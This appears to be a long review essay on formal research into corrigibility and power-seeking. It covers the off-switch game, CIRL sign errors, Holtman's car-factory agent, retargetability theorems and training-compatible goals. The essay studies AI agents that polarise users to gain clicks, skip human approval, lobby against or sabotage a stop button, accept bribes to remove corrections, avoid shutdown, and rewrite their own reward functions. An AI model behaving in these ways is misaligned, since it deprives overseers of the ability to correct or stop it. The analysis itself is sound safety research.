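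The strong left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from either of the other two sources. Showing this user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one therefore immediately lowers expected clicks by 0.3. By our own calculation, if 15 left-wing posts follow and we ignore discounting, showing the right-wing post increases total expected clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each later post by more than two percentage points.

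The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning on five users: two on the left, two on the right and one centrist. They stored the value estimates in a table because this version of Q-learning provably converges to the optimal policy, whereas a neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. The result therefore shows that tampering was optimal in this environment, but it is weaker evidence about whether the larger systems that companies use would learn to tamper.

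For the left-wing users, the trained policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, despite their low click rate. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click. It treated right-wing users the opposite way, and it did not try to polarise the centrist. The same phases appeared with users outside the training set.

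A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then kept to the source with the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training runs still converged on tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that the incentive to tamper was small, although the comparison is imperfect because the crude policy polarises users a little too. About three of its ten random recommendations come from the opposing side.

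A better test would be to train the same algorithm on users whose opinions never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the exploitation of tampering by this comparison, but they infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations instead. The inference seems reasonable here, since there is no other obvious reason for a recommender to show a left-wing user a long run of right-wing posts.

A reward for predicted clicks would probably be hard to use in practice, because someone would have to build a detailed model of each user's preferences and decide how those preferences would have changed without the recommender. If a user became interested in politics independently of the recommender, a system relying on the old model would keep recommending too little political content.

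### The off-switch game

Designers want a recommender to leave people's opinions alone, but they want a robot with an off switch to respond to what people do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot would have a reason to leave its switch working. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can:

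- act at once, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- wait, in which case the human either lets it act, which yields U, or presses the switch, which yields 0

The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility U, but it is uncertain what U is. In an ordinary MDP, this uncertainty makes no difference, because an agent unsure of its reward function behaves exactly as if its goal were the average of the possible reward functions. The uncertainty matters in the off-switch game because the human's choice of whether to switch the robot off gives the robot information about U.

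A rational human lets the robot act when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains the robot

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. Suppose U is +3 or −1 with equal probability. If the robot waits, it gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. If it acts at once, it averages 1, so waiting gains 0.5.

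The result depends on the human choosing well. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whatever the value of U. By our calculation, waiting is then worth 1.5 − 2p, which is 0.5 − 2p more than acting. If the human errs more than a quarter of the time, the robot does better by acting without waiting.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If we keep the values +3 and −1 but change their probabilities, the results are:

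| Robot's probability that U is +3 | Gain from waiting, with a perfect human | Human error rate above which waiting loses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.3% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the limiting case where the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. They add that we sometimes want a robot not to wait for the human's decision. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

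In their own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets the robot act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less rational human. In our example with equal probabilities, β = 2 gives an average error rate of 28%, but waiting still gains about 0.04, whereas it would lose 0.06 if the error rate were fixed at 28%. The value of waiting therefore depends on which mistakes people make as well as how often they make them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

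Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed how a robot's uncertainty affects its usefulness in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy signal of what the human wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, which suggests that designers should not make robots as uncertain as possible. Uncertainty beyond that level made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

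They also point out a limitation that matters outside the one-move game. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

### A sign error

All the expectations in the off-switch game come from the robot's own beliefs, so the result guarantees little if those beliefs are wrong in a way the robot cannot detect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with small games. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a human's reward function without knowing exactly what it is.

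In Carey's first game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do. But one robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, so the faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever the human says about θ.

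In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in these games lowers the average by 2.5, and because no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot predicts no harm that shutting down could prevent.

The negative average depends on Carey's choice of numbers. We calculate that the human can get 1.5 − 25.5f on average, where f is the share of faulty robots. This is −1.05 when 10% are faulty, as Carey assumes, and positive when fewer than about 6% are. A faulty robot ignores the human regardless of f.

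Carey then tries several repairs. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can always ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that takes the risky one. That averages 0.9. But if there is a way around the place where shutdown is possible, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too, so they achieve nothing. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down works if the detour slightly reduces the robot's total reward, but fails if the detour slightly increases it.

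The earlier theorems remain true, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given its evidence. Carey argues that this assumption will often be false in practice, since a real system will rely on approximations, and that designers want an off switch for the cases where their other precautions have failed. This seems to be a sound criticism of using uncertainty as the only safeguard. The games cannot show how often such errors in the robot's beliefs would occur.

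### Seeing only part of the situation

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant with the right goal and a correct model may still have a reason not to wait for a perfectly rational human's decision.

In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files on the human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

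| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the human learns nothing from the request. The human then refuses with version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees with version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, so the overall average is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern and knows when to refuse, which raises the average to 1.75.

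Letting the assistant tell the human the code type would also solve the problem. The human could then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal arrangement has the assistant always defer if it can report everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything it knows.

Partial improvements in information or communication can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the best policy is for the assistant always to ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, the best average rises to 4/3, but the assistant must run one type of code without asking to achieve it. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the assistant one extra message changes it from always deferring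 to almost never deferring.

In these examples, the assistant skips the human's approval because doing so is better for the human, so readers may wonder why it is a problem. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything a person cares about, so maximising them by avoiding oversight could do harm. That is plausible, but the danger then comes from the payoffs, as Carey had already identified, rather than from the hidden information. Garber and colleagues leave open whether their counterexamples resemble common situations. Their results describe optimal play in a single round, and they note that algorithms that fail to find the optimum may behave differently.

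### A car factory with a stop button

Designers could also leave the agent's goal fixed and cancel its incentive to control the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) develops such a design for a corrigible agent, one that does not resist when authorised people correct it or switch it off. Holtman built a simulator, a formal model and the proofs at the same time, and describes how each affected the others.

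The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps, building ten cars per step. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. At the end of step 6, people will press a button, after which a petrol car is worth −2. The agent can give up one car in a step to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent knows the whole environment.

Without any correction, the agent switches to electric cars when people press the button, but lobbies to delay the press. If one lobbying action can delay the press by five steps, the agent lobbies every fifth step and the press never happens. Holtman first tried changing how much an electric car is worth after the press. Raising the value to 2 stopped the lobbying, but at 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Someone would therefore have to find the exact value before switching the agent on.

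Holtman used the simulator to test formulas that would make the agent calculate this balance itself. The chosen formula pays the agent a one-off sum when people press the button:

payment = (value of continuing under the old rewards) − (value of continuing under the new rewards)

If we ignore the 25-step limit and use Holtman's discount factor of 0.9, building petrol cars forever under the old rewards is worth 200, and building electric cars forever under the new ones is worth 100. The payment of 100 makes up the difference, so the agent's total from the press onwards is 200, the same as if the press had never happened. Lobbying therefore gains nothing and means building one fewer car. In a causal diagram, a path would still run from lobbying, through the time of the press, to utility, but the payment makes the effects along that path cancel.

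More runs showed that, as a side effect, the corrected agent plans before the press as if it will never come. In one run, the agent gave up production at step 6 to build a petrol line it would never use. In another, it could have protected its ability to build electric cars by giving up one car, but it did not. It lost that ability soon after the press and then built nothing, because petrol cars were now worth −2. Holtman therefore added a penalty for losing the means to carry out the new instructions. This became a sixth requirement for corrigible agents, alongside the five that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015.

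Holtman found a more surprising failure while working on the proof, which he could not complete without assuming that the world behaves the same whichever reward function the agent has stored. An agent could make that assumption false by building a device that reads the stored reward function and sabotages electric car production if it finds only the new rewards.

The device would never go off, because the real agent stores a combined function that includes the compensating reward. But the formula estimates the value of the new rewards for a hypothetical agent that has only those rewards, and for that agent the device does go off. In the arithmetic above, if sabotage halved this estimate from 100 to 50, the compensating reward would rise to 150 and the agent's total to 250. When Holtman added this option to the simulator, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier button press.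 Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and designed a new formula that makes it impossible. The new proof needs only one of the original three assumptions.

The remaining assumption is that the agent preserves its reward function. In one simulator run where it does not, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars to remove the correction, and the agent accepts a bribe of six cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it refuses until the offer reaches 5,006 cars. A large enough bribe can overcome any fixed penalty, and Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible world.

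Holtman also ran earlier designs through the simulator, mainly to check the code. Soares and colleagues had predicted that an agent with one of these designs would build an arm that presses its own button if it loses a bet, and would then bet even at bad odds. The simulated agent did this at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, from 30% upwards. Holtman's own agent took the bet only at even odds or better, but it too built the arm when there was no penalty for doing so. Holtman's remedy is to ensure that interfering with the button always carries a penalty, which has to come from the environment because the formula cannot provide it.

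The second version of Holtman's paper mentions another case, in which an agent that provably meets all six requirements still does some lobbying for other reasons. Carey and Everitt reviewed the field in *Human Control* (2023) and wrote that no algorithm yet gave a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

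## Theorems that do not require optimal behaviour

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies, and that in large environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over, and point out that researchers keep improving learned policies towards the optimum. But an agent that earns close to the optimal reward may still behave very differently from an optimal agent. In an example from their appendix, an agent that knows only three of its five options tends to go the opposite way from one that knows all five.

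### POWER for an agent with limited knowledge

POWER assumes optimal choices, so it implies that anyone who can choose a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one of the tickets wins. Turner and colleagues therefore define a suboptimal version of POWER, in which the agent follows the best policy it knows for each reward function instead of the optimal one.

Their example gives the agent 10^(10^10) actions, a number with about ten billion digits. From Start, half of the actions lead to Left and half to Right. From Left, half lead to terminal state 1 and half to terminal state 2. From Right, one action leads to terminal state 3, one leads to terminal state 4, and all the others lead to terminal state 5.

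An agent that begins by acting at random will soon learn how to reach states 1, 2 and 5, but it has practically no chance of discovering the single actions that lead to states 3 and 4. The table assumes independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, so only the final state matters. Turner and colleagues derive the values at Start, and we calculated the rest in the same way.

| What the agent knows | POWER at Start | POWER at Left | POWER at Right | Chance of going left |
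|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach states 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/5 |

The agent's POWER at Start rises as it learns, although the environment has not changed. Learning also changes which state is worth seeking. Proposition 6.6 correctly ranks Right above Left for most reward functions when the agent can find all five outcomes, but the partly informed agent has more POWER at Left and goes there for two thirds of goals.

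This agent always picks the best outcome it knows how to reach. It goes the other way because the extra options on the right are hard to find. The example assumes three levels of knowledge and does not model a learning algorithm, but it shows that conclusions about optimal policies do not automatically carry over to policies that are not optimal.

### Swapping the targets of a decision procedure

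In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is good at achieving its goal. They study only how its choice changes when they permute the goal's parameters.

They introduce the idea with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each cell below lists the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple:

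| Death is best | After swapping death with the cherry | After swapping death with the apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

These are all six ways to assign the numbers. A utility-maximising player dies under the two utility functions in the left-hand column and survives under the other four.

To generalise this, Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes in a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and gives each outcome a probability. Let A be one set of outcomes (here, death) and B another (the two fruits). The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

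if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

In words, the same rearrangement turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.

The counting result then follows from the same pairing as in the left–right diagram. In any orbit, φ pairs each member that favours A with a separate member that favours B, so at least as many members favour B as favour A.

The earlier proof first had to show, from the values of each side, that the swap reverses the agent's preference. Here that step is part of the definition. The theorem is easy to prove, and the hard part is showing that a particular procedure meets the condition.

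A stronger version puts a lower bound on the size of the majority. If n rearrangements each turn A into B, and no two of them produce the same result from members that favour A, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. The rearranged parameters must also be among those we count as possible. The Pac-Man example has two such rearrangements, so the ratio is at least 2 to 1.

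Turner and Tadepalli give an example of why the swaps must produce different results. They construct a procedure that favours death for three of six parameters, and both swaps turn death into survival for each of the three. These six swaps produce only three different parameters, so the ratio of parameters favouring survival to those favouring death is only 1 to 1.

This theorem resolved whether more copies of an option make the tendency stronger, a question Turner and colleagues had left open. In the left–right diagram, the agent can settle in three single states other than Terminal, so avoiding Terminal is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit at γ = 1. The 76% we found for uniform rewards is just above that minimum.

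When the size of the larger set is not an exact multiple of the smaller, the guaranteed ratio is rounded down to a whole number. With three outcomes on the right and two on the left, the guaranteed ratio is only 1 to 1, although the fully informed agent in the five-outcome example goes right for three fifths of goals. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the exact ratio of 3 to 2 holds.

### Careless, random and stubborn players

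Many procedures that nobody would call optimal are retargetable. For the six Pac-Man utility functions, the results are:

| How the player chooses | Survival likelier | Tie | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann choice at temperature 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
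| Always death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A player that wants the worst outcome survives as often as one that wants the best, because death is the worst of the three outcomes for only two of the six goals. Turner and Tadepalli say that the player that accepts anything worth at least 3 favours survival for two thirds of goals, but by their own figures it does so for only two goals and is indifferent for the other four. The theorem still holds because the player doesn't favour death for any goal.

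Boltzmann choice gives each outcome a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T is the temperature. At temperature 1, the player nearly always picks the best outcome. We calculate that above a temperature of about 10.4, survival is more likely than not for all six utility functions. Choice is then random enough that the two worse outcomes together are more probable than the best one, so less competence strengthens the tendency to survive here.

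The random player is the extreme case. It counts as retargetable from death to fruit because the condition applies only to parameters that make a player favour death, and no parameters do that for this player. A player that always chose the cherry would qualify for the same reason. Neither player responds to its goal, so calling them "retargetable" is misleading.

A random player survives two times in three, but it would not look for another route if someone blocked the way to the fruit, whereas a player that wanted the cherry would. The theorem does not distinguish between the two, but the worry about power-seeking AI is mostly about behaviour like the second player's.

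Only the player that always chooses death fails the test. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the n-to-1 result holds for any procedure that chooses among options using only their expected utilities, as long as B contains n copies of A. One such procedure is to draw a few options at random and take the best.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that find some outcomes more easily than others, and learning usually produces such agents. In the five-outcome example, the fully informed agent is retargetable from left to right by swapping state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4, while the partly informed agent is retargetable from right to left by swapping state 5 with state 1. By the same counting argument, the two agents have opposite tendencies in the same environment.

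### A learner with five actions

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to learning in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. They consider only the first move and ask whether a learner will tend to choose *down* or one of the other four actions.

Their learner is a bandit algorithm, which tries actions repeatedly to find out which gives the highest reward. Each action has a fixed reward, and the bandit's estimate for an action is the last reward it received for taking that action. On each of 100 trials, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it tries one of the others. Afterwards it settles on the action with the highest estimate.

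If one action is strictly the best, the bandit settles on it with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

Turner and Tadepalli treat this bound as close to 1 and conclude that the bandit favours the other four actions over *down* by 4 to 1, but they do not specify ε. The bound is 92% if the bandit explores one time in ten, but only 22% if it explores one time in a hundred.

With so little exploration, the tendency can reverse. The proof allows any initial estimates, so suppose those for the other four actions are far too low and ε is 1%. The bandit will then keep choosing *down* until it happens to try something better. By our calculation, for three fifths of the ways to assign five different rewards, it is more likely than not to settle on *down*. An ε above about 2.8% is enough to prevent this in 100 trials. The result therefore holds for a bandit that explores enough, but whether it does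 depends on the training process and is not determined by the reward function.

Another complication is that this parameter assigns rewards to actions instead of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it chooses *down*. An agent with arbitrary rewards for its actions still tends to choose one of the other four and die, whereas one with arbitrary rewards for outcomes tends to choose *down* and live. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but less useful to the people who build agents.

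### Leaving the first room

In their longer analysis of the game, they consider whether agents tend to leave the first room. They combine proofs about ideal planners with other researchers' results and some judgement about what learning algorithms can do, but they did not train any agents.

Turner and Tadepalli first suppose that every screen has its own reward and that the agent maximises the reward of the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. The agent can reach far more screens by leaving, since the rooms, scores and inventories all vary. If n times as many screens require leaving as do not, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions lead the agent to leave as to stay. They do not count the screens, so n is unknown. An agent could also leave, come back and finish on a screen it could have reached without leaving. They treat such screens as favouring staying, which only makes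 the estimate more cautious.

A reward that gives a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet is closer to what a designer might write. An agent that stays can finish with the first room's key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, a torch or an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of any of these three items turns a preference for the key into a preference for something outside, so leaving is favoured over staying by at least 3 to 1 across permutations of the item values.

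Both results assume an agent that can find the best final screen, but a learning algorithm has to come across an item before the item's reward can have any effect. Turner and Tadepalli consider DQN, a version of Q-learning that estimates values with a neural network. In published experiments it scored zero on the game, so it never picked up even the first key. If rewards come only from items, DQN receives zero at every step whatever the items are worth. It should therefore learn the same behaviour every time, and changing the items' values cannot retarget it to leave the room.

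This is a good argument, but it depends on the type of reward. A reward for getting closer to the key might teach DQN something different.

Go-Explore, a later algorithm that returns to promising places before exploring further, solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli think it probably explores well under item rewards too, which would make it retargetable.

They also describe an intermediate algorithm that can explore three rooms beyond the first. It can finish with nothing, a key, a sword or both, and each item has a different positive value. They argue that if the agent stays in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values would make it leave for the sword. But holding both is worth more than holding either one, so an agent that finds the best outcome will leave the room regardless of the values, and their conclusion holds without the swap.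 The agent leaves because there is more treasure outside, and a human player would leave for the same reason.

The steps of the overall argument have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Retargetable procedures favour the larger set in every orbit | Proof |
| An agent that maximises the reward of its final screen tends to leave | Proof, given that more screens require leaving than do not |
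| An agent that maximises the value of its items tends to leave | Proof, given the game's map |
| DQN cannot be retargeted out of the first room by item rewards | Inference from published scores |
| Go-Explore can | Judgement |
| Value iteration tends to favour power-seeking even if we stop it early | Conjecture |
| Better learning algorithms are more retargetable | Speculation |
| Advanced reinforcement learning will train agents that seek power in the real world | Speculation |

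Turner and Tadepalli support the last two claims with an analogy. A good learning algorithm can train an agent for many tasks, so its users can direct it towards different outcomes. They wrote that training an agent in 2022 was not dangerous, because no agent could learn the long series of actions needed to stay on against its designers' wishes. If an agent can learn such actions, users can retarget it towards goals that require them, just as they can probably retarget Go-Explore towards treasure outside the first room.

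The analogy seems reasonable for ability. But a useful algorithm only has to learn the tasks people give it, whereas the theorem requires a swap to work for every goal that favours staying, including goals nobody would choose. The prediction also depends on different reward functions training different goals into the agent, an assumption that Turner and Tadepalli label as speculation.

### Is reward the agent's goal?

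Turner by then doubted the usual picture of how reward relates to goals. In a 2022 essay that Turner and Tadepalli cite in a footnote, Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target, meaning that trained agents will not in general come to pursue reward itself. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which changes how the agent behaves in similar situations but doesn't give the agent a description of what to want.

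Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen habits such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button delivers reward, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because its training has only strengthened thoughts about rubbish.

The proof that Q-learning finds the policy with the most reward requires the agent to try every action again and again. Turner points out that a robot that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself. Turner also argues that if training selects for getting high reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects.

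The objection is much weaker in a small grid, where an agent can easily try every action in every cell thousands of times. Training with tabular Q-learning, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did, makes the agent's behaviour match its reward function almost by design, so it is poor evidence that the two will match in systems that can't explore everything. Turner later limited the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment.

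If Turner is right, the two sets of theorems are not equally affected. The results of Turner and colleagues concern policies that are optimal for a reward function, so they do not apply to an agent that pursues something else. Retargetability requires only that changing the parameter changes the outcome in the right way. If swapping the rewards for two items reliably produces an agent that fetches the other item, the counting argument applies whatever the agent pursues. Someone would have to show by experiment that the swap has this effect, and the Montezuma's Revenge analysis did not include such an experiment.

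Turner has since written that the 2021 paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the optimisation target, and that the 2022 paper does so less, partly because of later edits. Turner remains proud of the 2021 paper and considers it well written within its scope, but regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. Turner still finds the 2022 theory beautiful and thinks it has a chance of applying to realistic agents. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) was harsher, describing thousands of hours of work on power-seeking theorems as misdirected by the belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers.

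In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner disagrees with the many people who have more recently taken cheating by language models as evidence that reward is the target after all. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to do the task, which is different from trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

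In the same essay, Turner concedes that language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner had overlooked this in 2022 and now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still does not expect training to produce it spontaneously. In a reply, a reader questions whether the distinction between gaming a task and seeking reward is a natural one, and Turner accepts that it is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone which of the two a model is doing.

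## Which goals training leaves open, and whether counting them predicts behaviour

If a trained agent need not pursue its training reward, we need another way to describe its possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider every goal consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. They then ask how many of these goals would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

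### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an MDP into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in all the visited states. They assume the agent learns one goal from this set, but not necessarily the reward function its designers used.

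Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in an experiment published in 2022, the agent went to the end instead. Krakovna and Kramar borrowed this result and its picture, and trained no agents themselves.

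CoinRun shows that training can leave the goal open, but it fits the rest of their argument less well. Their definition of the set admits far more goals than the two types they describe. Screens with the coin in a new place never appear in training, so a compatible goal can give them any rewards, including a high reward for standing in an arbitrary spot halfway through the level. If training picked a compatible goal at random, the agent should usually have headed for an arbitrary screen. It went to the end of the level instead, so it carried a pattern over from the training screens to the new ones.

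### Swapping the reward for shutdown

In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a new state where one action leads to a terminal state, Off, and the others lead elsewhere. Off gives its reward only once, and no reward is negative. The proof uses recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to.

Suppose γ is 0.9, Off has a reward of 8, and the agent can instead enter a room with a reward of 0.5 and stay there. Staying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 80, so the agent stays on.

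The same swap works whenever V, the discounted number of visits the agent can make to the room, is greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, Off's reward must be at least V times the room's reward, so it is the larger of the two. After the swap, the agent collects the larger reward V times in the room, while Off gives the smaller reward once.

The swap does not change any reward the agent received in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also compatible. If n recurrent states meet the condition on V, there are n such swaps, and the agent's choice is retargetable in the sense of Turner and Tadepalli. In every orbit within the goal set, at least n goals then favour avoiding shutdown for each goal that favours shutdown, so the share that favour avoiding it is at least n/(n + 1).

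The number n depends on the agent's patience. Suppose the new state opens onto a row of 100 rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them. A room d steps away has V = γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ), which gives these guarantees by our calculation:

| γ | Rooms with V above 1 | Guaranteed share that avoids shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

### What the result assumes

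Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold:

- the agent learns a goal during training
- training picks this goal at random, with equal probability, from the training-compatible set
- the environment has finitely many states and actions
- no reward is negative
- the discount factor is high
- the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state

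The last assumption describes a large change of setting. It ensures that every room used in a swap is new, so no swap alters a reward from training. But the proof also seems to require the reverse, that the agent could not have reached the new state during training.

To see why, suppose the agent spends training in a state called Home, which gives a reward of 1 per step, although it could have left for the new state at any time. The new state gives 0 and leads to either Off, which gives 5 once, or a room where the agent can stay and receive 0 per step. At γ = 0.9, staying at Home is worth 10 and leaving is worth at most 4.5, so this goal is compatible with training. If we swap the rewards for Off and the room, leaving is worth 45. An agent with that goal would have left, so the swapped goal is not compatible with training.

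In this orbit, two compatible goals favour shutdown and only one favours avoiding it, although the theorem with n = 1 implies that at least half should favour avoiding it. This problem does not arise if the new situation is a separate level or task that the agent had no way to enter. If the agent could have entered it but stayed out, that behaviour is evidence about its goal and rules out some of the goals that would make it avoid shutdown.

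### One payment or many

When the agent has few alternatives, the share of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal depends heavily on the rule that Off gives its reward only once. In the three-state machine at γ = 0.9, that share is 95% under this rule, but only 50% under the convention of Turner and colleagues, in which Off gives its reward at every step.

Both figures assume rewards between 0 and 1, and the range matters too. The table gives our own calculations of how often avoidance is optimal at γ = 0.9, with either one or ten rooms in which the agent can stay, each a single step away:

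| Rewards drawn uniformly between | One room, Off pays once | One room, Off pays at every step | Ten rooms, Off pays once | Ten rooms, Off pays at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 95% | 50% | almost 100% | 91% |
| −1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| −1 and 0 | 5% | 50% | 38% | 91% |

If the agent receives Off's reward at every step, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, because the agent receives that amount at every step whatever it does. If the agent receives Off's reward only once, it keeps receiving the added amount only while it stays on. It then has a reason to stay on when rewards are positive and to shut down when they are negative, regardless of how many rooms it could visit. Krakovna and Kramar require nonnegative rewards, so they in effect assume that nothing is worse than being off after that single reward.

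Which convention is right depends on the goal. An agent that wants points in a game gets no more after it stops playing, so a single reward is reasonable. If an agent wants the world to contain more trees, the world will still satisfy that goal to some degree after shutdown, which is closer to a reward at every step. With many rooms and no negative rewards, the choice hardly matters, and most goals favour staying on under either convention.

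### Do rearranged goals describe real agents?

The hardest assumption to defend is that every compatible goal is equally probable. Discussing the left–right diagram of Turner and colleagues, Thorstad objects to this kind of counting in general and calls talk of rearranged goals "motivationally inert". The full version of the diagram has eight states because the agent passes through an entrance on each side.

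Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, each of the two lasting states on the left at 2, each of the two on the right at 1, and the starting state and the entrances at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of one lasting state on the right, the agent goes right. If we swap it with that of one on the left instead, the agent goes left.

These values have 1,680 distinct rearrangements. By our calculation, a patient agent avoids shutdown under 72% of them and prefers it under 19%, and the rest are ties. But the agent acts on the values it has, so we can't use the 72% to predict what it will do. Thorstad suggests the figure is meant to show that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other sets of values, and under most of those it would avoid shutdown.

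Thorstad uses an analogy to explain why he doubts that counting goals predicts behaviour. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who likes robbery and thinks helping is terrible, but it does not follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of rearrangements of the values that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but it does little to make the person more likely to commit one.

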